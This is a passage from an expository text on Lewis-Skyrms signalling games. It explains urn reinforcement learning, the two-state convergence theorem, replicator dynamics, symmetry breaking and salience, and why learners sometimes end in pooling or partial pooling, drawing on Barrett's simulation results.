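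The players can win the next round in four ways, and the probabilities add up to 37/72, or about 0.514, compared with 36/72 before the first win. Their chance of success has risen from 1/2 to 11/18 in state 1 and fallen from 1/2 to 5/12 in state 2, so the gain is slightly larger than the loss.

The table shows what each kind of second win would do.

| Second win | Chance of it in the next round | Mutual information afterwards | Chance of winning afterwards |
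|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, signal A, act 1 | 16/72 | 0.05 bits | 0.53 |
| State 2, signal B, act 2 | 9/72 | 0.08 bits | 0.56 |
| State 1, signal B, act 1 | 6/72 | 0 | 0.50 |
| State 2, signal A, act 2 | 6/72 | 0 | 0.50 |

A win can destroy information. If the second win comes in state 2 with signal A, both of the sender's urns hold two A balls and one B ball. The sender then uses A two-thirds of the time in either state, so the signals again carry no information about the state. But losses leave the urns unchanged, so the odds are 25 to 12 that the second win will strengthen the emerging code. Reinforcement makes information likely to grow, but a proof has to show that this tendency eventually outweighs the wins that weaken the code.

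### What the theorem states

Argiento and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the proportion of rounds the players win tends to 1 as the number of rounds increases. They also prove that the players come to use A for state 1 and B for state 2 with probability 1/2, and the opposite code with probability 1/2. In either case, almost all the balls in every urn eventually fit the code.

"With probability 1" allows exceptions. The players could draw mismatched balls forever, just as a fair coin could always land heads, but all such sequences together have probability zero.

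The players don't have to start with exactly one ball of each kind. They still reach a code with probability 1 as long as every urn starts with some of each kind, although other starting numbers may make one code more likely than the other. The theorem does require two equally likely states. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, call the two-state case "very special" because the same learners can get stuck before they reach perfect signalling when there are more states.

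### A quantity that is zero when signals carry no information

The players have four urns with two kinds of ball in each, which makes eight counts to follow, but half of them are redundant. Whenever the sender adds an A ball to the urn for state 1, the receiver adds a ball marked 1 to the urn for A, so these two counts stay equal. The same holds for the other three pairings of a state with a signal. The sender's urns are therefore enough to describe the whole system.

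Let x1A be the number of A balls in the sender's urn for state 1, divided by the total number of balls in both of the sender's urns. Define x1B, x2A and x2B in the same way, so that the four shares add up to 1. The proof relies on the quantity

Q = x1A·x2B − x1B·x2A.

To see what Q has to do with information, compare how often the sender uses A in each state. The probability of A is x1A/(x1A + x1B) in state 1 and x2A/(x2A + x2B) in state 2. Subtracting the second fraction from the first gives

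P(A | state 1) − P(A | state 2) = Q / [(x1A + x1B)(x2A + x2B)].

The urns are never empty, so the denominator is never zero. Q is therefore zero exactly when the sender uses A equally often in both states. In that case, the probability of state 1 stays at 1/2 after either signal, so the signals carry no information about the state. If Q is not zero, each signal changes the probabilities and carries some information. A raises the probability of state 1 when Q is positive and of state 2 when Q is negative.

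The same quantity describes the receiver:

P(act 1 | A) − P(act 1 | B) = Q / [(x1A + x2A)(x1B + x2B)].

The players' chance of winning is 1/2 plus half the product of these two differences. After the first win, for example, Q is 1/25 and both differences are 1/6, so the chance of winning is 1/2 + 1/72 = 37/72. Since both differences have the same sign as Q, their product can't be negative. The players therefore never do worse than chance, and they do better exactly when the signals carry information.

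This also rules out a case that Skyrms raised about the game itself, in which the signals are fully informative but the receiver always does the wrong act. Players who start with one ball of each kind cannot reach that outcome, because every win changes both players' urns in the same direction.

### Why the players leave the uninformative states behind

Each round is random, but an extra ball makes less and less difference as the urns fill up. In the long run the shares therefore stay close to the path they would follow if every round produced exactly its average effect. A differential equation describes that path. Leaving out a constant that affects only the speed, Hu and colleagues write it as

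dx1A/dt = x1A (y1A − H), where y1A = x1A / [(x1A + x1B)(x1A + x2A)].

The other three shares have matching equations. H is the average of the four y's, each weighted by its share, and equals twice the chance of winning. Hu and colleagues observe that these equations have the form of the replicator dynamics, with state-signal pairs in place of strategies.

When the sender's two urns hold equal numbers of balls, y1A equals P(state 1 | A)/P(state 1), the ratio from which Skyrms builds his measure of information. A pairing then grows if the signal raises the probability of the state by more than the average factor. Martínez objected that Skyrms's measure cannot help explain why players adopt their strategies, because it can be calculated only after they have adopted them. But in the urn model, the players have provisional strategies from the first round, and the resulting ratios affect what they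 learn next. Learning still depends on payoffs, since the players add balls only when they win.

An especially simple case shows how the equation works. Suppose the sender's urns are equally full, and the share of A balls in the urn for state 1 equals the share of B balls in the urn for state 2. Call this share p. The four equations then reduce to one:

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

If p is 1/2, the sender is choosing at random and p does not change. If p is 0.6, the rate of change is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.096, so p rises further. If p is 0.4, the rate is −0.096 and p falls further. The only other values at which p does not change are 1, where the sender uses A for state 1 and B for state 2, and 0, where the sender uses the opposite code.

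For the full equation, Huttegger and colleagues represent each combination of the four shares as a point in a tetrahedron. The points where Q is zero form a curved surface that divides the tetrahedron, with one signalling system on each side. Argiento and colleagues prove that the average change is zero at every point on this surface, at the two signalling systems, and nowhere else. They also prove that the average change increases Q where Q is positive and decreases it where Q is negative, so Q tends towards 1/4 at one signalling system or −1/4 at the other.

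Mathematically, Skyrms's claim rests mainly on the instability of states in which the signals carry no information. The system can remain in such a state, but the smallest amount of information tends to grow.

The players start on the surface, with all four shares equal to 1/4. If they followed the differential equation exactly, they would stay there and never learn to signal. They leave because their draws are random. The first win changes Q from 0 to either 1/25 or −1/25, and reinforcement then tends to move Q further from 0. Chance also decides which code they move towards.

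### How the proof rules out failure

The table of second wins shows that chance can bring the players back to the surface. Argiento and colleagues therefore have to prove that the players do not settle there.

They start with Q², which measures distance from the surface regardless of which code is emerging. On average, learning increases Q² whenever it is between 0 and its maximum of 1/16. If the players kept returning to values in between, these increases would add up without limit, but Q² cannot exceed 1/16. So Q² must settle either at 1/16, where the players have a signalling system, or at 0, where they are pooling.

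The proof uses the randomness of the draws to rule out most kinds of pooling. After n rounds, random variation still tends to move Q away from zero by an amount proportional to 1/√n. From that distance, Q has at least a fixed positive chance of never coming close to zero again, however large n is. So with probability one, Q eventually stays away from zero.

This argument fails at the edges of the surface, where one signal or one state has almost none of the balls. For example, if a sender has nearly stopped using B, almost every win adds the same kind of ball, so there is too little random variation for the argument to rely on. Argiento and colleagues call this the trickiest part of the proof.

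A comparison with Pólya's urn shows that the sender cannot end up using only one signal. In that standard model, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. The proportions settle at a random value, but with probability 1 that value is strictly between 0 and 1, so neither colour disappears. In the signalling game, the share of all balls that are in the urn for state 1 behaves like the share of one colour in Pólya's urn, but with an additional pull towards one half, which makes it even less likely to shrink to zero. Since the model treats states and signals symmetrically, the same is true of each signal's share.

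Hu and colleagues later extended part of this result to any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. They proved that the players' chance of winning never falls on average from one round to the next, and that it always settles at some value. With two states and two signals, that value is 1, but in larger games it can be lower.

### How long does it take?

The theorem only describes what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit, so we have to rely on simulations to see how many rounds the players need to develop a usable code. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the two-state game 1,000 times, with a million rounds in each run. The players typically won more than 99.9 per cent of rounds. In three runs they won fewer than 80 per cent, but these runs also approached a signalling system when Barrett continued them.

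The slow runs are unsurprising because learning under this rule slows down with experience. Players with bad luck early on may have many balls in the wrong proportions, and each new win then makes only a small correction.

A million rounds is far more practice than many real learners would get. Roth and Erev argue that a learning model's intermediate predictions may matter more than its limit for explaining observed behaviour. Similarly, they say, even if every coast eventually becomes a sandy beach, we need to know about different kinds of rock to explain why some now have cliffs. The people in the experiments they studied played each game only ten times. After ten rounds, the urn players would often have a weak code at best, since even the most favourable pair of opening wins gives them just 0.08 bits.

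Skyrms's claim that signals can acquire information still holds, because it requires only that their information rise above zero, which happens with the first success. But the guarantee of near-perfect signalling applies to learners with a great deal of time and a world that stays the same.

### Why the content never quite becomes a proposition

Propositional content is harder to reach, because the players never remove a ball and so their signals never completely rule out a state.

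Suppose the sender and receiver are settling on A for state 1. The sender's urn for state 1 still contains the one B ball it started with. After n rounds this urn holds at most n + 2 balls, so the probability that the sender will use B in state 1 is at least 1/(n + 2), which is about one in a million after a million rounds. B excludes state 1 only if the entry for state 1 in B's content vector is −∞, but that entry can be no lower than about −19 after a million rounds and about −29 after a billion.

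With probability 1, the sender will still mistakenly use B in state 1 infinitely many times, at longer and longer intervals. The chance of this mistake shrinks, but no faster than the series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum grows without limit. These mistakes are compatible with the theorem because they become too rare to affect the long-run success rate.

Hu and colleagues show that in the two-state game, there is a positive probability that the players eventually stop adding balls for pairings outside the code. But the balls already in the urns remain, so the sender still occasionally draws them.

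Barrett prints the contents of the urns after a million rounds of a successful run of a game with three equally likely states. One of the signals had 333,141 balls in the urn for its own state, three in the urn for another state and one in the urn for the remaining state. Its content vector, with its own state first, is about ⟨1.58, −15.2, −16.8⟩. In a perfect signalling system it would be ⟨1.58, −∞, −∞⟩. The quantity of information in the signal is within about 0.0002 bits of the maximum, yet by the strict definition the signal has no propositional content.

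The difference is negligible in practice, and one could reasonably call a definition too strict if its result depends on four balls after a million rounds. Skyrms and Barrett's looser definition ignores the leftover balls because it takes a signal's content from the exact equilibrium that the players' behaviour approximates. Birch had suggested using the nearest separating equilibrium instead, whether or not the players are close to it.

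The two proposals differ early in learning. After a first win in state 1 with signal A, the nearest separating equilibrium is the one in which A is sent only in state 1. On Birch's proposal, A would therefore mean "state 1" after a single success, when the probability of state 1 given A is only 4/7. Skyrms and Barrett object that "closest does not mean close", and on their proposal A would have no propositional content until the players had come much nearer to a signalling system. They do not specify how near, so the model does not determine the round in which a signal starts to express a proposition.

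## What does symmetry breaking explain?

Two urn players who begin with one ball of each kind almost certainly end up with a code, but nothing in the game favors the one they reach. Swapping the two signals changes no payoff, which makes the swap a symmetry in the modern sense. Brading, Castellani and Teh (2003), in *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking*, illustrate the idea with a figure that looks the same after its left and right halves change places. In the draft of *Signals*, Skyrms writes that selection and learning, which he calls the adaptive dynamics, achieve meaning "by breaking symmetry".

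### A puzzle older than signalling games

Greek philosophers disagreed about whether names belong to things by nature or by convention. In a set of lecture slides, Skyrms cites the late ancient commentator Proclus, who reported that the atomist Democritus thought names arise by chance. Diodorus of Sicily similarly wrote that the sounds made by the first groups of people had no meaning at first, and that different groups ended up with different languages because each arranged its expressions by chance.

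Skyrms sides with Democritus against the main rival view, which was that some signals originally had their meaning by nature, as part of an innate code. He replies that since Darwin this no longer counts as an explanation, because we would still have to explain how the code evolved.

But an appeal to chance conflicts with the old principle of sufficient reason, the principle that nothing happens without a reason why it happens rather than something else. *Correlated convention* (Skyrms 2014) traces its use in arguments about symmetry. Anaximander held that the earth stays still at the centre of the universe because it has no reason to move one way rather than another. Dante imagined a man who starves between two equally distant and equally tempting foods. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Pierre Curie generalised the idea, claiming that the symmetries of causes reappear in their effects.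 If nothing favours one signalling system over its mirror image, it seems that neither should arise, a problem Skyrms calls the curse of symmetry.

Dante's man can choose between his two foods by tossing a coin. Tossing coins separately doesn't solve the signallers' problem, because they need to pick the same code. If the sender and the receiver each toss a coin to choose a code, they always succeed in the half of cases where their choices match and always fail in the rest. Their average payoff is ½, no better than if they had ignored the signals. They have to break the symmetry together, but without a language they cannot agree on how.

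### How selection settles on one code

Skyrms's simplest demonstration uses the replicator dynamics with one population of senders and another of receivers. He leaves out the strategies that ignore the state or the signal, so only two codes remain. The first pairs signal A with state 1 and signal B with state 2, and the second reverses this. Let p be the share of senders who use the second code and q the share of receivers who do.

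A sender with the second code succeeds whenever she meets a receiver with the same code, so her average payoff is q. A sender with the first code gets 1 − q. The average over all senders is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the second code's advantage over that average comes to (1 − p)(2q − 1). The replicator equation multiplies this advantage by the strategy's current share. The same reasoning applies to receivers, which gives

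dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

The signs of 2q − 1 and 2p − 1 make each population move towards the code that most of the other population uses.

The shares stop changing at five points.

| p | q | Who uses which code | Success rate | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Everyone uses the first | 1 | Returns |
| 1 | 1 | Everyone uses the second | 1 | Returns |
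| 0 | 1 | Senders use the first, receivers the second | 0 | Moves away |
| 1 | 0 | Senders use the second, receivers the first | 0 | Moves away |
| ½ | ½ | Both populations are evenly split | ½ | Usually moves away |

At the third and fourth points, everybody fails all the time. They are rest points only because the equations have no mutation, so a code that nobody in a population uses cannot spread there. If a few senders or receivers used the other code, they would do better than the rest of their population and multiply. Only the two signalling systems are stable.

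Which one wins depends on whether p + q is above or below 1. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives

d(p + q)/dt = (p + q − 1) × [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

The expression in square brackets is the share of encounters in which the sender and receiver use different codes, which is the current rate of failure. It is positive unless everyone already uses the same code. So if p + q starts above 1, it keeps rising until everyone uses the second code, and if it starts below 1, it keeps falling until everyone uses the first.

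Suppose 70 per cent of senders but only 40 per cent of receivers start with the second code. The sum is 1.1, so the second code will eventually win. Most receivers use the first code, so senders at first shift towards it, and p dips to just under 0.68. Meanwhile receivers shift faster towards the second code, and once more than half of them use it, the senders turn back. During the dip, the information that signals carry about the state falls from 0.12 bits to about 0.09, even though the success rate rises throughout. This can happen because selection favours success and increases information only where that helps.

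Skyrms also gets this result in a single population whose members sometimes send signals and sometimes receive them. Of the four possible types, two use the same code in both roles and two would misunderstand their own signals. Whichever consistent type is more common at the start takes over.

When Skyrms adds back the strategies that ignore the state or the signal, almost every starting point still leads to a signalling system if the two states are equally likely. The average payoff rises along every path, so the populations cannot cycle, and all the other equilibria are unstable. Huttegger proves the result for a single population with all sixteen combinations of strategies. He adds that the two signalling systems attract equally large sets of starting points, because swapping the codes leaves the equations unchanged.

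### Where does the asymmetry come from?

"Almost every" starting point excludes those where p + q is exactly 1. For these, the right-hand side of the equation for p + q is zero, so the sum never changes. A population that starts with p at 0.7 and q at 0.3 moves to the point where both are ½ and stays there. The senders' lean towards one code exactly offsets the receivers' lean towards the other, so selection establishes neither.

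Curie's principle predicts that an evenly split population will not arrive at a signalling system. As Rosen (2005) states it, the principle is that an effect is at least as symmetric as its cause. Swapping the codes leaves both the evenly split population and the equations unchanged, so it must leave the outcome unchanged too. A signalling system would change under the swap, so it cannot be the outcome. If a population governed by these equations ends up with one code, it must have started with an uneven split.

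Balanced starting points form a single line across a square of possibilities, so a starting point chosen at random has no chance of falling exactly on it. But their rarity doesn't matter if Skyrms's explanation has to start from one. He wants to explain how signals get meaning when they have none to begin with, and in a population whose signals have no meaning, the senders are evenly split. If the receivers are also evenly split, the population starts at the point from which the equations never move it.

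As in urn learning, the argument therefore depends on the balanced state being unstable. Suppose p and q both start at 50.1 per cent. The excess over one half grows roughly in proportion to its own size. If they start at 50.0001 per cent instead, the excess is a thousand times smaller, but it takes only about two and a half times as long to reach ten percentage points. Huttegger compares such states to a gas in which every molecule is at rest, which the laws of motion allow but the slightest disturbance ends.

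The replicator equations describe an infinite population and contain no disturbances, so Skyrms has to add them from outside the model. In a finite population, chance births and deaths would supply them. In urn learning, the random draws supply them, and the first win upsets the initial balance.

This does not violate Curie's principle if we count the draws among the causes. For every sequence of draws that leads to the first code, an equally likely mirror-image sequence leads to the second. Rosen cites Paul Renaud's generalisation of the principle, according to which a symmetric collection of causes has a symmetric collection of effects. Here it applies to the set of possible histories of play. Half of them end in each code, so the odds remain symmetric even though each history breaks the symmetry.

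Skyrms concludes that "the principle of sufficient reason is defeated by symmetry breaking". This seems too strong for the replicator model, where the starting shares are a sufficient reason for the outcome. In the urn model, the draws determine which code arises. Whether each draw had a sufficient reason depends on whether the chances in the model stand for real indeterminacy or for small causes that the model leaves out, which Skyrms does not need to settle. His argument defeats only the inference that neither code will arise if nothing in the game favours either, but Lewis seemed to need salience because of that inference.

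### Why some code, but not why this one

Suppose two players use A for state 1. Skyrms has a good answer to why they have a code at all. The balanced state is unstable, and only signalling systems are stable. This answer is robust, because it would have been the same if the players had ended up with the other code.

The same facts do not explain why they use A for state 1 and not B, since those facts apply equally to both codes. In the replicator model, we can point out that p + q started below 1, but then we have to explain that. In the urn model, we can only recount the history of the draws. Democritus would not have expected a theory of meaning to do better. If the link between a word and its meaning is arbitrary, its explanation should include something arbitrary.

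The argument also does not show how any actual code came about. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, observe that philosophers build such simulations to show that conventions can emerge from the bottom up, not to portray real processes faithfully. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine calls Skyrms's account a "how-possible" story and says such stories are more compelling when they start from limited, generic resources. By that standard, the lack of any favoured code is an advantage, because the players start with less.

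### Information that depends on the code

Suppose an observer knows that a pair of players has settled on a code but not which one. If the two states and the two codes are all equally likely, there are four equally likely cases. Signal A occurs in two of them, in state 1 under the first code and in state 2 under the second, so an observer who sees A should still give each state a probability of ½. When the probabilities are averaged over the codes, A carries zero bits about the state.

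A carries 1 bit in favour of state 1 given the first code, and 1 bit in favour of state 2 given the second. The signal and the code carry this information only together, and neither alone is informative about the state. But once the observer has seen a state together with its signal, they can identify the code, and every later signal is fully informative.

The information is still objective, because for a pair that has settled on the first code, the frequencies behind it are facts about that pair. But "A carries 1 bit about state 1" is short for a claim about A as used by particular players. If we pooled many pairs, half using each code, A would carry zero bits by the overall frequencies, even though every pair communicated perfectly. Likewise, a word that Diodorus's scattered groups used for different things might carry little information across the inhabited world but a great deal within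 each group.

The replicator model raises a related difficulty. When the senders are evenly split between the codes, A carries no information about the state, even though each sender already uses a different signal for each state. A receiver learns nothing only because he doesn't know which code the sender is using. As one code spreads, A becomes more informative, reaching 0.28 bits when 80 per cent of senders use the same code and 1 bit when they all do. This increase comes from greater agreement among the senders, since no individual sender gets any better at distinguishing the states.

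For this reason, the urn model supports Skyrms's claim better. Its sender starts out using both signals equally often in each state, so learning has to connect signals to states as well as choose between codes. The signal is therefore uninformative at first for the individual player, not just across a mixed population.

The number of possible signalling systems grows quickly with the size of the game, from six with three states and three signals to about 21 trillion with sixteen of each. Players who reach any one of them have settled a great deal that the rules left open, which is why some philosophers treat the random draws themselves as a source of information.

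### What if one signal has a head start?

Real signals are seldom perfectly symmetric. Darwin suggested that language may have begun when some unusually wise ape-like animal imitated the growl of a predator to warn its companions. A growl is already associated with predators, so it stands out as a signal for one. Skyrms accepts that such natural salience may have given many signalling systems "an initial boost", but he concentrates on what he takes to be the worst case, where there is no natural salience.

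He also thinks salience is easy to add. In a passage that VanDrunen and Herrmann quote, he proposes moving the initial probabilities away from exact symmetry. In the replicator model, even a tiny shift decides the outcome. If the senders are evenly split and 51 per cent of receivers use the second code, that code wins. In the urn model, an initial bias only changes the odds. Suppose each of the receiver's urns begins with two balls that fit the first code and one that fits the second, while the sender has one ball of each kind. Their first success then fits the first code two times out of three, but the players may still end up with the second.

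A head start of this kind explains why this code arose and not the other, which the symmetric model cannot do. The code is no less arbitrary in Lewis's sense, because the other code would have worked just as well.

VanDrunen and Herrmann show how a head start can itself come from learning. They simulated a game with sixteen states in which the receiver learns from a natural cue before the sender takes control of the signals. The cue follows a fixed code for the states some of the time and is otherwise random. Senders adopted the natural signals more often after long exposure to a weak cue than after brief exposure to a perfect one. After 10,000 rounds with a cue that followed the code only 20 per cent of the time, senders adopted the natural signal for about 98 per cent of states, and the players succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent without the cue. After 100 rounds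 with a perfect cue, senders adopted the natural signal for only 12 per cent of states.

Precedent can act as another kind of salience. *On Salience and Signalling in Sender-Receiver Games* (LaCroix 2019) introduces games in which players usually draw from their urns at random but sometimes choose whichever option has the most balls. If they choose that option half the time, a sender with two A balls and one B ball uses A with probability 5/6 instead of 2/3. VanDrunen and Herrmann report that such players reach signalling systems significantly faster and get stuck less often. Neither code stands out at the start of these games, but chance makes one more successful and the players then exploit the difference.

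One code may also have a higher payoff than another. VanDrunen and Herrmann describe vervet monkeys in Cameroon that give a loud alarm call for dogs on the savannah but a quiet one in the forest, where the dogs come with human hunters. Suppose success has a payoff of 1 with the first code and r with the second, and the second code starts with the same share of senders as of receivers. The second code then spreads only if that share is above 1/(1 + r). A higher payoff therefore lowers this threshold, whereas the starting point determines whether the code is above it. If the second code's payoff is ten times as high, it needs a share of just over 9 per cent. Below that, the worse code still wins, because a better code is of little use to someone who rarely meets anyone else using it.

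The same thing happens in simulations with sixteen states. When VanDrunen and Herrmann rewarded one code ten times as much as any other, players on average adopted only about half of its signals. Rewarding it a thousand times as much hardly changed this. So even when there is a very good reason to use a particular code, adaptive learners may settle on something else.

### Is salience always a help?

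Some defenders of Lewis think Skyrms has misjudged what salience does. *Salience, inductive reasoning and the emergence of conventions* argues that conventions can emerge spontaneously only if people share conceptions of salience. People who learn from experience have to treat some occasions as repetitions of others, and they could not coordinate if each grouped the occasions differently. Skyrms's model does not refute this, because although it removes any difference between the two codes, it gives the players urns that already sort every round into state 1 or state 2 and every signal into A or B. His result shows that neither code needs to be salient, but it does not show that learners can do without any shared way of classifying what happens.

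Postema objects to natural salience itself. On his reading, Lewis and the economist Thomas Schelling, from whom Lewis took the notion of salience, meant practical reasoning that people do in common, not a tendency for some things to catch the eye. Janssen (1997), in *Focal Points*, similarly distinguishes between approaches in which players reason from differences in how their options are described and approaches in which they adapt over time. If Postema is right, a few extra balls in an urn cannot represent what Lewis meant. But salience would then be more exposed to Huttegger's objection that it presupposes the understanding it is meant to explain.

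VanDrunen and Herrmann find that natural salience can prevent signalling, which is a more direct problem for Skyrms. In one of their models, the sender chooses which of two channels to use, such as two kinds of sound, and the receiver chooses which to attend to. One channel matches the state some of the time if the sender leaves it alone, and the receiver tends to learn to attend to it. But the sender's early signals are random, so whenever he uses that channel he replaces a fairly good cue with a useless one, and both players do worse. He therefore learns to leave it alone, and the receiver ends up relying on the natural cue instead of the sender's signals.

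When there are sixteen states and the cue follows its code 60 per cent of the time, a receiver who relies only on the cue succeeds in at most 62.5 per cent of rounds. Players in the ordinary game, which has no natural cue, average about 91 per cent. VanDrunen and Herrmann conclude that Skyrms is right about salience when the players already share a channel and need only settle what its signals mean, but that a signal too well suited to its meaning can prevent them from sharing a channel at all. Perfect symmetry is therefore not always the worst case, and Darwin's ape might have done better with a sound that initially meant nothing.

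## When does learning fail to produce an informative signal?

Urn players are no longer guaranteed to reach a signalling system if one state is more common than the other, or if there is a third state.

### When one state is much more common

Suppose state 1 occurs 90 per cent of the time. A receiver who ignores the signal and always does act 1 succeeds in 90 per cent of rounds, so communication can raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

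The receiver also needs much better information before a signal becomes useful. If the states are equally likely, a signal that makes state 2 even slightly more probable gives him reason to do act 2. If state 2 starts at 10 per cent, signal B has to raise its probability above 50 per cent, so the sender must be more than nine times as likely to send B in state 2 as in state 1. A sender who is just beginning to distinguish the states will fall well short. The receiver then does best to ignore her signals, and while he ignores them, she gains nothing by distinguishing the states better.

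Skyrms describes the same trap in a population. Half the senders always send A, half always send B, and every receiver does act 1, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A few new senders who use a different signal in each state do as well as the rest. But new receivers who respond to the signals succeed only half the time, because most senders ignore the state. If the states were equally likely, everyone would succeed half the time, and the newcomers could survive until they were common enough to help one another.

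Urn players can get stuck too. Suppose the receiver almost always does act 1, and the sender uses A and B equally often in state 1. In state 2, the players still add a ball whenever the receiver draws act 2, but this happens very rarely. By a rough calculation, playing a hundred times as many rounds gives them a hundred times as many balls for state 1 but less than three times as many for state 2.

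Signals in a pooling population may still be slightly informative. Huttegger shows that a stable pooling population can include a few senders who use a different signal for each state, so signal A may be a little more common in one state than in the other. This information doesn't change what the receivers do.

Mutation can move a population out of pooling. Skyrms reports a result of Josef Hofbauer and Huttegger, who added a small amount of random mutation to the replicator dynamics. If senders and receivers mutate equally often, pooling is unstable if the probability of the more common state is below a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. Above the threshold, pooling attracts nearby populations. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable whatever the probabilities of the states. Mutant receivers help because some of them respond to the signals, which gives senders a reason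 to distinguish the states.

Both results follow from one condition. Let q be the difference between the probabilities of the two states. For very small mutation rates, pooling is unstable when

receivers' mutation rate / senders' mutation rate > 4q² / (1 + q²).

With equal rates, this puts the threshold at about 0.789. At odds of 0.9 to 0.1, receivers have to mutate about 1.6 times as often as senders. Huttegger and colleagues later wrote, without restricting the odds, that equal rates are enough, but they are enough only below the threshold.

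Pooling is most likely where it reduces payoffs least, since players who already succeed 90 per cent of the time have little to gain from a code. But a rare state can matter a great deal, as in Skyrms's example of a predator. If the right response to state 2 has a payoff of 9 instead of 1, always doing act 2 has the same average payoff as always doing act 1. Under the replicator dynamics, the game then behaves like one with equally likely states, and almost every population learns to signal.

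### Partial pooling

With three equally likely states, players can settle on a code that distinguishes some states but not others. Suppose the sender uses signal A in states 1 and 2, and sometimes B and sometimes C in state 3. The receiver does act 3 after B or C, and chooses randomly between acts 1 and 2 after A. They always succeed in state 3 and succeed half the time in the other two, for an overall success rate of two-thirds. Signal A is an informational bottleneck because it covers two states, while B and C are synonyms.

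The obvious remedy is to keep C for state 3 and use B for state 2, but it works only if both players change together. In *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, Barrett and Zollman (2008) work out what happens if the sender changes alone. The players still succeed every time in state 3 and half the time in state 1, but they now always fail in state 2, because the receiver does act 3 after B. Their success rate falls from two-thirds to a half. The receiver can't improve matters alone either. If he did act 2 after B, he would fail whenever the sender used B in state 3 and gain nothing in state 2, because she never uses B there.

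Barrett reports the urn contents from a run that ended this way after a million rounds. The sender's urn for one state held 186,293 balls for one signal and 146,829 for its synonym. The receiver's urn for the ambiguous signal held 206,214 balls for one act and 126,805 for another.

Nothing pushes these proportions towards an even split or towards either extreme. Both synonyms succeed whenever the sender uses them, so she adds balls of each kind in proportion to those already in the urn, as in Pólya's urn. The same is true of the receiver's two acts, because the two states they match are equally common. So with probability 1, neither synonym dies out, and no signal becomes free for the state that needs one.

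### What urn learning guarantees in larger games

Hu and colleagues represent each possible outcome as a pattern of lines, where a line joins a state to a signal if the players keep succeeding with that pairing indefinitely. They prove that, for any number of equally likely states and any number of signals, no line in the final pattern belongs to both a synonym and a bottleneck.

To see why, suppose the sender uses both A and B in state 1 but also uses B in state 2. The line between state 1 and B breaks the rule, because state 1 has another signal and B has another state. In state 1, A succeeds every time and B only some of the time, so the sender gradually stops using B there. B is then used only in state 2, which repairs the code. In partial pooling, the spare signal belongs to state 3, so the sender gains nothing by trying it in state 1 or state 2. A code can therefore keep both kinds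 of flaw as long as no single line involves both.

Hu and colleagues also prove that learning has a positive probability of ending in any pattern that obeys this rule and gives every state and signal at least one line. With three states and three signals, there are six signalling systems and nine patterns of partial pooling. Their result that the chance of winning tends to rise doesn't rule out partial pooling, because players can still stop at a point where no small change would help.

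The lines in the pattern divide the states and signals into separate clusters, and the players' eventual chance of winning is the number of clusters divided by the number of states. Partial pooling with three states has two clusters, so the players' chance of winning is two-thirds. A game with equal numbers of states and signals, and more than one of each, always ends with at least two clusters. The players therefore end up at least twice as successful as chance, and their signals always carry some information. Complete pooling is impossible in the long run if the states are equally likely.

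The calculation also refutes a conjecture of Barrett's. He never saw urn players settle on a success rate below one half, and he suggested that they never would in a game with at least as many signals as states. In a game with eight states and eight signals, one signal can cover seven states while the other seven signals are all synonyms for the eighth. This pattern has two clusters, so its success rate is only a quarter, and by Hu and colleagues' theorem its probability is positive. That probability must be very small, since Barrett saw no success rate that low in a thousand runs.

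### Why populations escape more easily than urn players

Huttegger found similar results for the replicator dynamics. If the states are not equally likely, or there are three or more of them, a substantial set of starting points does not lead to a signalling system. Skyrms reports simulations by Kevin Zollman with three equally likely states, in which 4.7 per cent of runs ended in partial pooling and the rest in signalling systems.

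Partial pooling can break down in a population. Senders do equally well with any mixture of the synonyms B and C, and receivers do equally well with any mixture of the two acts they perform after A, so selection doesn't hold the population at one mixture. Chance births and deaths can move it until every sender uses B in state 3 and every receiver does act 1 after A. Communication then always fails in state 2, and nobody uses C. Newcomers who send C in state 2 and respond to C with act 2 lose nothing when they meet the others and succeed in state 2 when they meet each other, so they spread.

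Huttegger concludes that only signalling systems withstand both selection and this kind of drift. Mutation has a similar effect. In simulations that Skyrms reports, populations with mutation rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent always ended up close to a signalling system.

Urn players cannot escape this way, because drift slows and stops as their urns fill. In Barrett's four-state simulations, 23.2 per cent of runs were still failing after 100,000 rounds and 21.9 per cent after a million. When he extended the simulations to 100 million rounds, with only 100 runs, 19 per cent were still failing.

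### How often do urn players fail?

Barrett ran each game in the next table 1,000 times, with a million rounds per run and equally likely states. The last two columns describe the mildest flawed code, which has one bottleneck covering two states and one pair of synonyms.

| States and signals | Runs that failed | Success rate of mildest flawed code | Information in that code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% | 2/3 | 0.92 of 1.58 bits |
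| 4 | 21.9% | 3/4 | 1.5 of 2 bits |
| 8 | 59.4% | 7/8 | 2.75 of 3 bits |

Barrett's breakdown shows that his 59.4 per cent failure rate for eight states counts every run in which the players won less than 87.5 per cent of rounds, not less than 80 per cent as he says. Most of these failures, 54.8 per cent of all runs, had success rates between 75 and 87.5 per cent, where one would expect codes with a single flaw. So larger games fail more often, but the typical failure is milder.

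Learning does worse when the states are not equally likely. Barrett also ran a three-state game 100 times for each of several sets of probabilities, again with a million rounds per run, and recorded the success rate each run approached, shown in brackets.

| Probabilities of the states | Signalling system | Succeeds in two states or partially pools | Succeeds only in the commonest state |
|---|---|---|---|
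| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 92% | 8% (0.67) | 0% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% | 31% (0.7) | 0% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% | 58% (0.75) | 0% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% | 80% (0.8) | 8% (0.6) |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% | 63% (0.9) | 37% (0.8) |

In the last row, no run reached a signalling system, and in more than a third of runs the players did no better than if the receiver had ignored the signal. Those runs are the clearest failures of learning in Barrett's simulations, because partial pooling still leaves the players with a useful code.

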